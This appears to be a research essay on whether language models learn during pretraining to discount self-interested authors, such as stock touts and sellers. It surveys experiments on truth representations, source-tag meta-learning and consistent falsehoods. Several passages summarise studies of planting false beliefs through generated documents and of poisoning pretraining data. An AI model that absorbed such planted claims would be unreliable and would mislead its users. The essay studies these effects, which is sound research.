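# Do language models learn to discount self-interested or manipulative authors during pretraining?

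## What it would mean for a model to discount an author

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and almost nothing to "of". To write, the model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

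The probabilities depend on parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Developers first set these in pretraining, the longest stage of training. They run text through the network and, at every token, adjust the parameters slightly to make the token the author wrote more probable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

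A language model acquires knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text. It can continue "'A Room of One's Own' was written by" more accurately if its parameters store the fact that Virginia Woolf wrote the book. But training includes no separate check for truth, and many people who write on the web profit when readers believe them. For example, a stock tout who owns shares in a small mining company might post on a forum that their price will double by spring, so that he can sell them for more. Training raises the probability of "double" in his sentence just as it raises the probability of "Virginia Woolf" in the sentence about the book. After many thousands of such posts, a model might have learned to give touts' claims less weight, or it might have learned only to write like a tout.

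### Who writes the training text

The usual starting point for pretraining data is Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of over 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists Wikipedia, the blog host blogspot.com and eBay among the archive's most frequent domains. Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, which excludes much of social media. It also captures very few banner adverts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports an analysis of more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages that found no text adverts, because adverts load separately from the page around them. The promotion that reaches a model is therefore in ordinary pages and posts.

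Much of the text on the web comes from authors who have something to gain. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl by format. Product pages made up 11.5%, press releases and other news from organisations 3.4%, spam and short adverts 2.2%, and organisations' "about" pages 1.7%. Together, these formats, whose authors are usually self-interested, make up nearly a fifth of the corpus, against 3.6% for encyclopedia-style articles. Because the labels describe a page's form and give little information about motive, the tout's post would fall outside that fifth, under comment sections (8.3%) or perhaps personal blogs (22.9%).

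Developers filter this material before training, with mixed effects on how much text by self-interested or manipulative authors remains. In the same corpus, a filter for educational value cuts the share of product pages to 4.1%. Another widely used filter, DCLM-fasttext, cuts it to 2.8% but raises the share of comment sections to 12.4%. In *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model for business use, adverts and lifestyle, entertainment and sports news together made up more than half of the web-crawled data the developers sampled, and they cut back the advertising. Some marketing still gets through filters. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) found documents of heavy or pure marketing in the "high" quality tier of Nemotron-CC, a large public corpus. Filtering is a discount applied by developers, not by the model, so it isn't evidence of how a model treats the documents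 that remain.

### Base models and assistants

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no settled character of its own. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a forum thread well means modelling the people in it, including their goals and writing styles. Given the tout's thread, a good base model should produce another enthusiastic post by the tout.

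Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, mostly through further training on dialogues in which the assistant's replies are helpful and accurate. An assistant asked whether to buy the mining shares may well warn the user about anonymous tips, but that warning could come entirely from post-training. The two kinds of model can differ even in how they predict a coin toss. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a test in which a user's coin flip decides whether the next task is harmful or harmless. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the coin as fair, while the post-trained version put extra probability on the side that led to the harmless task. Evidence about pretraining should therefore ideally come from base models, and results from assistants need more careful interpretation.

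### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

"Discounting the tout" could mean any of these:

- Recognising the text as promotion. Asked what kind of text the post is, the model answers correctly.
- Representing its source. Something in the model ties the claim to this author, so that it can answer "who said the shares would double?"
- Discounting it in context. With the post in the prompt, the model's estimate that the shares will double rises less than it would after the same words from a neutral party. The weights (the network's parameters) stay as they were.
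- Discounting it at training. After training on the post, the model internalises the claim less than it would have from a neutral author. To internalise a claim is to take it into the weights, so that the model later answers related questions as if the claim were true.

Only discounting at training would answer the question about pretraining, and a model could have any of the other abilities without it.

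Even small models can learn to recognise commercial bias. Idahl and colleagues trained models as small as 0.6 billion parameters to grade documents on a five-step scale of commercial bias, among other properties, though they checked the grades against another model's and not against people's. But recognising bad advice does little by itself to stop a model from following it. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six leading models an adviser while they looked for a safe download among dangerous websites, a real bargain among scams, or a code change that fixed a security hole. Malicious advice lowered their success rate by about 41 percentage points on average. Yet when asked to rate the value of the advised action from −1 to 1, the models rated bad advice below zero on average and good advice above it. With only 24 tasks, the size of the drop is a rough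 estimate, but there is a clear gap between how the models judged advice and how they acted on it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, with the same distinction between misjudging a source's reliability and failing to use a correct judgement.

Even an explicit instruction may not close that gap. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models received a reliable and an unreliable source and had to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. The unreliable source still influenced 9 to 24% of summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 32 to 43% of those by Llama 3.3 70B, both models of an earlier generation.

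A model already has to represent a source in order to imitate it. A base model that writes breathless posts under the tout's username and dry ones under an analyst's has linked each name to a style of writing. We can't infer from this how it would answer a question about the mining company that mentions neither of them.

Discounting in context looks closer to the goal. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed an estimate less after another player's deliberate advice than after "spying" on that player's actual answer. But a model does this while processing a prompt that contains both the source and the claim. Training makes small changes to the weights so that the written tokens become more probable, and those changes may not capture what the model can work out in a prompt.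 *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) finds that the two methods generalise differently. For instance, a model may be able to reverse a relation stated in the prompt but fail to do so after further training on the same statement, unless the training data spell out the reversal. Similarly, a model reading a post might infer that the author should be ignored because he owns the shares, yet never build that inference into its weights.

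One experiment comes close to showing this. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on generated documents that asserted false facts, each with a notice at the top saying that someone had inserted the document to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in egregious falsehoods but made little or no difference for plausible ones. The experiment tested a warning label rather than an author's motive, and the models had already finished pretraining. Even so, the result means we can't assume that a model learned less from a text just because the text is plainly untrustworthy.

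Psychologists have argued over a similar effect in people. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants sentences about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues doubt that this shows automatic belief, since participants had no reason to care whether the sentences were true. Later experimenters did not find the effect with sentences whose falsity would matter to the reader, such as "Patrick is a good father". Sperber and colleagues think people understand a statement by provisionally treating it as true, while a parallel check on the speaker determines whether they accept it. Next-token training has no obvious counterpart to that check, so if a model has one, it must have learned it.

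### Competence and motive

Sperber and colleagues say that a reliable informant must be competent, meaning that she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it. Their example is Joan, whom you can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one, even though her knowledge is the same. Wu and colleagues call the check on a speaker's motives "motivational vigilance". They divide it into attention to intentions (whether the speaker means to help or to manipulate) and attention to incentives (whether the speaker stands to gain from deceiving).

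The tout may know the mining company better than anyone on the forum and have good reason to hide what he knows. A seller also gains from being believed, but her interest is obvious, and much of a product page is true. The stated weight of a drill is probably right, while "the best drill you will ever own" deserves almost no trust, so the right discount depends on the claim as well as the author. An astroturfer has a motive too, but also poses as many independent people, so ten posts may deserve only as much trust as one. A sincere author who owns no shares but has misread the company's accounts is as wrong as the tout, and the only reason to discount her is her lack of competence.

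A model could easily discount touts for reasons other than their motives. If touts also tend to write badly and know little, a model that discounts sloppy forum prose will appear to detect self-interest, but it will fail to discount a polished press release.

### How large the discount should be

Suppose a reader thinks, before seeing any recommendation, that the mining share has a 0.3 chance of being good. A disinterested analyst recommends 80% of good shares and 20% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the reader's belief after the analyst's recommendation should be

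P(good | recommended) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

The tout recommends nearly everything he holds, including 95% of the good shares and 90% of the bad. The same calculation gives 0.285 / 0.915, so his post raises the reader's probability that the share is good only from 0.30 to about 0.31.

| Source | Recommends good shares | Recommends bad shares | Belief after a recommendation |
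|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested analyst | 80% | 20% | 0.63 |
| Tout | 95% | 90% | 0.31 |
| Sincere guesser | 50% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Someone who gets it backwards | 20% | 80% | 0.10 |

How much a recommendation should change a reader's belief depends on the ratio of the two rates, which is 4 for the analyst and about 1.06 for the tout. A rational reader ignores the tout's praise rather than concluding that the share is bad. A recommendation counts as evidence against a share only if the source is more likely to recommend bad shares than good ones. The tout's silence would be stronger evidence than his praise, since belief should fall to about 0.18 if he declined to recommend a share. The guesser's recommendations deserve about as little weight as the tout's, but because the guesser lacks knowledge, so the size of a discount cannot show which of the two reasons produced it. Psychologists have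 a fuller model in which the listener works out such rates from the speaker's incentives.

Finished models do not follow this arithmetic closely. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes tests in which Gemma and Qwen, two families of open models, answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a prediction from a source of stated reliability. With four options, a prediction from a source that is right 25% of the time carries no information, and one from a source that is right 0% of the time can be ruled out. Both models shifted substantially towards the predicted answer in both cases.

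### What would count as discounting at training

A test needs two claims that match in everything except who makes them. Take two invented mining companies, each of which has supposedly won a drilling licence. (A licence suits the purpose better than a price forecast, because it is either there or not.) In the training documents a disinterested analyst reports one licence, and a tout who visibly owns the shares reports the other, equally often and in the same words. Afterwards the experimenter asks about both companies without mentioning either author. If I is the proportion of these questions that the model answers as though the claim were true, then discounting at training is a positive value of

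D = I(analyst) − I(tout).

The experimenter should also train a second copy of the model with the companies swapped between the authors, in case one company sounds more likely to have a licence.

A positive D could still mean that the model learned the tout's documents poorly. The experimenter can rule this out by asking the model what the tout claimed. If the model reports the claim correctly but doesn't answer other questions as if it were true, it has learned the claim and discounted it. Whether training did this by changing the weights less or by storing the claim with "according to the tout" attached is a separate question.

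Separating motive from competence takes another comparison. Wu and colleagues contrast an online promotion for a company's stock with a diary entry, and the same contrast works here. The tout could also record the licence in a private diary, where he is just as competent but has nobody to persuade. If the model internalises the diary's claim about as well as the analyst's, and the forum post's claim less well, then the discount depends on his motive.

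Finally, to test whether models learn this during pretraining, the comparison has to be run on copies of the base model saved at several stages. If D grows from one stage to the next, the model is learning to absorb less from self-interested authors. If D stays near zero while the model gets better at imitating the tout, it has learned his style without learning to discount what he says.

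## Why predicting text might, or might not, teach distrust of its author

Nothing in pretraining marks an author as trustworthy or untrustworthy, so a model that learned to discount touts would have to learn it as a by-product of predicting text. The argument that it could do so has six steps:

1. An author's aims affect what comes next in a text, so good prediction needs an estimate of who is writing and why.
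2. Models form such an estimate.
3. Claims by accurate authors help to predict other documents more than touts' claims do.
4. Training therefore stores accurate claims in a form the model can reuse in many contexts, while touts' claims stay tied to touts.
5. Signs of motive are enough to produce this effect, even when the model has never met the outlet's name.
6. Asked a neutral question, the model answers from the store of widely reusable claims.

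Experiments support the first two steps fairly well. The evidence for the others is weaker, and the third step may fail on much of the commercial web because self-interested authors repeat one another.

### Guessing who is writing

The first two steps draw on *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). An author's beliefs about the world and desires for how it should turn out lead to an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces a text. A model is given only the text so far, but it can predict the rest better if it infers those beliefs and desires. For example, a reader who realises that the tout wants the share price to rise can guess that his next sentence will urge people to buy soon.

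To show that a model can do this without labels, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believed one set of propositions, the second believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten propositions by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, then fitted a probe, a simple classifier, to the network's internal activations halfway through an article. The probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. Andreas also describes a similar result with real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in that network predicted whether a review's rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy.

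There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. If a process with hidden states generates the text, two states might make the same next word likely but lead to different words later, so an ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports finding these probabilities in the activations of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the same pattern in recurrent networks, an older type.

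But a model can fall short of the ideal. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that next-token training does not guarantee a full set of these probabilities. For some kinds of text, the representation the model predicts from omits some of the information. Real models can also identify an author without reliably using what they have learned about that person. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave saved copies of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, about a hundred innocuous biographical facts about Hitler in question-and-answer form. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, the model named him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% from one saved copy to the next.

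Other abilities came and went just as abruptly. In one test, the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3, and the model had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the pattern with 4. It scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Testing whether a model increasingly discounts self-interested authors will therefore require many closely spaced saved copies, because comparing only two could show a rise or fall that isn't part of a trend.

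### What the mixture formula rewards

If a model has learned from several kinds of source, its prediction is an average of what each source would write, weighted by how likely each source is to be the author. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this as

p(next | text) = Σ p(next | text, f) × p(f | text),

where the sum runs over the possible sources f. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) uses the same kind of average, with hidden concepts in place of sources.

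Take two web pages about one cordless drill, and suppose that only sellers and independent testers write about it. Sellers complete the sentence "The battery is" with "excellent" 95% of the time, and testers do so 40% of the time. The first page opens with "Transform your workshop today!", which makes a seller 90% likely. The probability of "excellent" is then

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.895.

The second page opens with "We ran each drill until it stopped", which makes a seller only 10% likely. The same sentence now gets

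0.95 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.455.

The model's estimate of who wrote a page also changes as it reads. If the second page then calls the battery excellent, the probability that a seller wrote it roughly doubles, to 0.095 / 0.455 ≈ 0.21.

Modelling the seller improves prediction. If the two kinds of page are equally common, a model that ignored the opening would have to predict "excellent" with probability 0.675 on both. Using the opening reduces prediction error on that one word by about 0.17 bits (a bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss). Over trillions of tokens, reductions like this mean that training strongly favours building a model of sellers.

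None of these numbers depends on whether the battery is good. A model that in effect represents the battery as weak, and sellers as praising it anyway, would give 0.895 and 0.455. So would a model that has learned only how often each kind of page praises the battery. The two make the same prediction error, so training on these pages cannot favour either. The formula explains why a model would learn to write like a seller, but not whether it would treat a seller's claims as true. Any pressure to represent the battery's quality accurately has to come from other text that depends on that quality, such as complaint threads and repair guides.

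### Accurate authors as a group

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) suggests that models learn what is true by grouping similar authors, since no single author is right about everything. Accurate sources tend to share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could represent these sources as a single "persona" and expect an unfamiliar author who resembles them to be accurate on new subjects too.

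The evidence comes from fine-tuning Alpaca, an early assistant model, on true answers to questions that people often get wrong. Its rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers cut the rate to 10%, and training on ordinary quiz questions did not improve it. This looks like a switch between personas, since the training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions. However, "no" is often the right answer in this dataset, so the model could have learned to say "no" more often without learning to tell true from false. On a second set of misconceptions, the truthful training raised the rate only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

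Joshi and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch on equations written by named agents. They gave each operator two possible meanings and chose one at random to count as true. When the data contained a group of agents who were reliable across operators, the model predicted that a reliable agent would also use a new operator correctly. When each agent was reliable on a different set of operators, the model got the new operator wrong even for the most reliable agent.

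This shows how a model could learn to tell reliable authors from unreliable ones, but not why it would favor the reliable ones. The unreliable agents also formed a group, and the model extended their false meanings to the new operator in the same way. Whichever agent the equation named, probes could read the true answer from the model's activations at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time. They recovered unrelated control answers less than half the time. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and selects the one that fits the agent. A model that treated the tout this way would repeat his claims whenever the text sounded like him.

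Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reduce the idea to a single hidden bit. In their toy data every example makes two statements, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both statements are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that uses the first statement to work out which kind of example it is reading will predict the second one better. With a very large number of possible answers, the saving is

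H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ).

This comes to a full bit when half the examples are correct, and to about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even at 99%, small transformers learned the distinction. They memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 training batches but began to separate true from false examples only after about 7,500. This delay makes sense because the network can't detect a false statement until it has stored the answer that the statement contradicts. It compares the statement it reads with the memorised answer. If the two match, they largely cancel out, and a later normalising step turns the small remainder into a confident next prediction. If they clash, the remainder is large and the next prediction is more spread out.

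In this experiment, "true" means whatever usually appears with the subject in the data. If most pages about a drill repeat a false battery life, the model memorises that figure, and an honest tester's figure conflicts with it.

The theory requires falsehoods to cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked at 2,913 news articles and found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record how the article presents an event. A correct report that a company did not win a licence would count as a certain-false mention of winning it, so the finding is weak evidence about unreliable authors. Their test on Llama 3 8B is more relevant. Putting two false statements before a third made the correct ending of the third about 4.5 times less likely than putting true statements there. The model seems to expect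 false statements to occur together, at least while it is reading.

Grouping text by something other than accuracy may be more useful for prediction. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods for eliciting true-or-false judgements from a base model without giving it correct labels. Most of the methods sorted political statements into left and right, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. If allegiance shapes text more than accuracy does, a model might group a partisan's honest reports with her propaganda. An apparent truth signal may also partly reflect familiarity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) added typos to statements and rearranged their words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and concluded that models' representations of truthfulness depend on a superficial resemblance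 to pretraining text.

### Which claims become reusable

*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for the fourth step, that training makes some authors' claims more reusable than others'. The researchers invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each in different styles, for example newspaper and social media. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on equal amounts of both, then checked which version it gave a higher probability in short, plain sentences that named no source. The model favored the newspaper version in 60.7% of comparisons with social media and 63.9% of those with novels. It favored correctly spelled versions over poorly spelled ones 59.5% of the time.

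This is discounting during training, measured with neutral questions, but the effect is modest and concerns style. The preference presumably came from pretraining, since nothing in the new biographies favoured newspapers. In the Pythia family of models, it grew with model size.

Li and colleagues suspected that models favour whatever kind of text usually agrees with the rest of their data. To test this, they attributed biographies to two sets of made-up newspapers, then added unsourced biographies that supported one set more often than the other. The model came to prefer the better-supported set, even on people for whom neither set had any support. It could also learn a less obvious cue, whether a publication's volume number was above or below 1,000. When the added biographies supported newspaper and novel styles equally, its original preference for newspaper style disappeared, and when they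 favoured novel style nine to one, the preference reversed. Other researchers have studied a similar effect, implicit meta-learning, with source tags.

So a model can learn less from a kind of author whose claims lack support elsewhere, at least in fine-tuning. But the cue about the author has to come before the claims. When Li and colleagues moved the newspaper's name to the end of each biography, the model no longer represented the two sets of newspapers differently. A model predicts each word from the words before it, so a disclosure at the end of a post ("I hold shares in this company") cannot affect how it predicts the claims above.

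The toy worlds described so far don't show whether motive could serve as the cue, because nobody in them gains from being believed. The writers in Andreas's world write what they believe, Joshi's agents use the wrong meaning at a fixed rate, and Ravfogel's false statements are random. These are all failures of competence. A single estimate of truthfulness for a whole page would not work for a seller, some of whose claims deserve more trust than others. Formal style is not a reliable sign of motive either, since press releases are also formal.

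Recognising something suspect about a document may not stop a model from absorbing its claims either. In *Believe It or Not*, a Llama model rated many of the generated documents as highly synthetic, yet still absorbed their claims when trained on them.

### What a neutral question reaches

The sixth step assumes that when a question names no author, the model answers from a common store of beliefs. Andreas doubts that such a store exists. He argues that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote the training text, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition, because beliefs belong only to the authors it models in context.

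The mixture formula points to the same difficulty, because a question is also text and carries hints about who will answer it. "Does this drill have a good battery?" might appear mostly on shops' own question-and-answer pages. If those account for 70% of its appearances and testers for the rest, the probability of "excellent" is

0.95 × 0.7 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.785,

and the seller's view dominates although the prompt did not mention a seller.

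Early models behaved much like this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the web is wrong. Their answers depended on who seemed to be speaking. Andreas reports that the same model's rate of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58% when the prompt attributed them to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories.

Joshi's arithmetic experiment cannot settle the matter, because every equation in it began with an agent's name. Li and colleagues' experiment with biographies comes closer, because its test sentences named no source. When they rewrote these sentences in the style of a novel, the newspaper version still won 64.8% of the comparisons with the novel version. If the model had only matched the style of the test sentence to the style of an author, the novel version should have won. So some of what a model learns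 seems to be available no matter who appears to be speaking, and the better-supported kind of source has an advantage there.

### When interested authors repeat one another

The argument's weakest assumption is that accurate claims predict more text than self-interested ones. Suppose a manufacturer says its drill runs for 12 hours, and 60 shops copy the description. Forty testers measure the battery life and get figures scattered around 7 hours. A model that has read one shop's page can predict the figure on the other 59 exactly, but one tester's result gives only a rough idea of the next. Storing the false figure therefore helps the model predict more than storing the accurate one. The same applies to any coordinated messaging, including state media.

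People who hope a model will outperform its sources usually expect the sources' errors to cancel out. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on chess games that could sometimes play better than any player in the data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, show how the same thing can happen with facts. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on text by 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong at random. When the model always gave its most probable answer, it was right more than 80% of the time. But this works only if the experts make different mistakes, so it doesn't help in the drill example, where the most probable answer is 12 hours.

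Abreu and colleagues describe another route for cases where many people share a misconception: the model can do better than its sources if those who write most about a subject are also those who know it best. For two experts a and b, their condition is that

(reward of a − reward of b) × (frequency of a − frequency of b)

must be positive on average over the test questions, where "reward" measures how good an expert's answers are and "frequency" is how much of the text on the question the expert wrote. For lawyers writing about law this is plausible. For products it may well be the other way round. If testers are right 90% of the time and sellers 30%, but sellers write 80% of the pages, the product is (0.9 − 0.3) × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.36.

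The most careful experiment on consistent falsehood is in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026). Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some datasets the errors were random, and in others they all followed one false rule. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

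| Model size | Against random errors | Against one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| 418 million to 3.08 billion | 54.5–56.8% | 49.3–50.7% |

Models somewhat favored correct solutions over randomly wrong ones, but not over consistently wrong ones. (The 48.8% is below half mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter.) When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the trained model preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, the model preferred it in 90%. The pattern also held for ordinary prose. Models trained on a mixture of real Wikipedia paragraphs and versions with names swapped consistently, such as "Japan" for every "France", did not prefer the real ones.

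In Krestnikov's results, how well false answers competed with the truth depended on whether the model could predict which false answer would appear. The results do not support an explanation based on storage, in which one true account takes up less room than many scattered errors. False rules that required the model to memorise more constants, up to 64, did no worse against the truth than simpler ones. Krestnikov cannot explain one exception to the result for consistent rules. A rule that made only the first multiplication in each problem wrong did do worse against the truth, with the correct solution at 55.6%.

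These datasets did not indicate who wrote each solution. If they had, a model might have separated the false rule from the true one, as Joshi's model did with its agents. Krestnikov's result shows that being true gives a claim no advantage over a false one that is equally common and regular.

One reply in defence of the original argument is that a seller's claim helps to predict only other sellers' pages, while the real battery life also helps to predict complaints, repair guides and the battery's rated capacity. No outside evidence of this kind tested Krestnikov's false rule, but it would test a 12-hour claim unless the manufacturer falsified everything else as well. This reply works well for a popular drill but poorly for an obscure mining share, where touts' posts may be most of the available text. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for information, builds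 the favourable case into its artificial internet, where true claims appear in several independent articles and planted ones typically appear in a single source.

The other reply is that a model can attribute all the copies to one source. In the mixture formula, one of the sources f could be "the manufacturer's product description", which would account for all 60 shop pages. The model could then predict each copy without storing the 12-hour figure as a fact about the drill. But the training objective doesn't require the model to store the figure as part of the description instead, and astroturfers vary their wording to hide the common origin.

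If the argument is right, a model should discount self-interested authors less the more they agree with one another. Touts who each push a different share don't support one another's claims, so the model should internalise those claims less than an analyst's. If a hundred shops repeat one figure, the model should discount it little or not at all, and might even believe the shops more readily than it believes the testers.

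## Models that learn which source tags to trust

Li and colleagues' results with made-up newspapers suggest that a model can learn less from a source whose claims lack support elsewhere. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) gave the first direct demonstration. Its sources had random strings of characters for names and no style or reputation, so the model could learn about a source only from its track record.

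Meta-learning means learning how to learn. Developers usually produce it deliberately, with algorithms that search for weights from which further training will work well. In implicit meta-learning, ordinary next-token training changes how much the model learns from later examples, depending on features of those examples such as a source tag.

### Two stages of training

The researchers gave each of 4,000 famous people an alias, a random string such as "xyz". They wrote six questions about each person, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They rounded most dates to the century or decade so that a birthday wouldn't identify the person. They also wrote one-line definitions that link an alias to a person and include a source tag, a string of six random characters. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that, according to the source "qwerty", xyz is Cleopatra.

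In stage 1, the researchers fine-tuned the base model Pythia 2.8B on definitions and answered questions, each as a separate document. Every definition had one of two tags, the first used only for correct definitions and the second only for incorrect ones. For example, a definition with the first tag identifies xyz as Cleopatra, and according to the answers in other documents, xyz was a queen who lived in Egypt and was born in the 1st century BC. A definition with the second tag identifies abc as Socrates, but according to the answers, abc was a king who lived in the UK and died in the 19th century. No document states which tag is reliable. The model can learn this only because definitions with the first tag help it predict other documents and definitions with the second do not.

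Stage 2 contained only definitions, all about new people. A definition with the reliable tag identified the alias bgn as Darwin, and one with the unreliable tag identified qwe as Curie. Both were correct this time. Because stage 2 had no questions, treating the two tags differently did nothing to reduce the model's training error. The researchers then asked about bgn and qwe without showing the definitions or the tags. In the paper's illustration, the model answers before stage 2 that bgn was a king, a sensible guess given how many royals are in the data. After stage 2, it answers that bgn was a scientist but still answers that qwe was a king.

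The 4,000 people fell into eight groups, several of which served only as comparisons:

| People | Stage | Definition | Questions in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Reliable tag, right | Yes |
| 1,000 | 1 | Unreliable tag, wrong | Yes |
| 400 | 1 | None | Yes |
| 400 | 1 | None (real names kept) | Yes |
| 320 | 2 | Reliable tag, right | No |
| 320 | 2 | Unreliable tag, right | No |
| 320 | 2 | New tag, right | No |
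| 240 | Neither | None | No |

Across 20 runs, the model answered more questions correctly about people whose stage 2 definitions carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences in learning "small but significant". Accuracy on these questions is an imprecise measure of learning, because a model can often guess a gender or an occupation. When the researchers asked for the name directly ("What is the name of bgn?"), the model got fewer answers right overall, but the difference in accuracy between the tags was substantially larger.

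This is close to the test with the two mining licences. The two sets of definitions differ only in their source, and D, the difference in how far the model internalises them, is positive. Each run used new aliases and tags and assigned people to groups afresh, which serves the same purpose as swapping the companies between the authors. Poor learning of one source's documents doesn't seem to explain the result either, since the model's prediction error on the definitions was practically the same for both tags. *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), a Cambridge doctoral thesis that returns to the experiment, stresses that the selectivity appears even though the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, treats all the statements identically.

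The model did not fully discount the unreliable source. In stage 1, it did slightly worse on people with a wrong definition than on people with no definition, so it had absorbed something from a source that was always wrong, even though this could only hurt its predictions. The first version of the paper, *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (2023), concluded that usefulness for predicting other text can't be the only reason a model internalises a statement. The later version suggests a simpler explanation, that the alias and the wrong name appeared next to each other.

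Stage 2 also included a third tag that the model had never seen, and on the name question the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. This is surprising, because an unknown source should presumably get less trust than a reliable one and more than an unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure why it happened. When they trained on the data from both stages at once, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. The two-stage experiment therefore shows that the model learned less from the unreliable tag than from the reliable one, but not that a good record earns a source more trust than no record. If anything, the results on the name question suggest that stage 1 reduced the model's use of both familiar tags, and reduced it more for the unreliable one.

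### What strengthens and weakens the effect

In the main experiment, each source was either always right or always wrong. The researchers also varied the sources' reliability, making the first tag right about a proportion α of people and the second right about 1 − α. At α = 0.5 the tags carried no information, and the model ignored them, internalising each definition according to whether the answers in its data supported it. The gap between the tags grew as α rose.

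At α = 0.95, the model internalised wrong definitions with the good tag more than right definitions with the bad tag, even though its training data included answers that showed which were right. A model can therefore accept an occasional falsehood from a source that is nearly always accurate, even against direct evidence. If the same holds for web text, a model would trust a paid article on a respected news site more because the text around it is accurate.

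Real sources rarely differ in reliability as much as the ones in the main experiment. In the earlier share example, 63% of the shares the analyst recommended were good, compared with 31% of the tout's. That corresponds to an α of about two-thirds, where the effect should be weaker than the headline result.

Another experiment suggests that a cue may need to be very reliable before it affects behaviour much. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3, Gemma and Llama models on multiple-choice questions, each with metadata that marked the right answer with probability p and a random wrong answer otherwise. The cue began to influence the models at a fitted p of about 0.88 for Llama, 0.89 for Qwen3 and 0.94 for Gemma. These thresholds may not carry over to documents, because the cue was inside the question, and a model that can work out the answer gains little from a moderately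 reliable cue.

The three parts of a definition (tag, alias and person) can come in six orders, and the effect was clear only when the person came last. When the alias came after the person, the model performed very poorly whatever the tag. This fits the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A".

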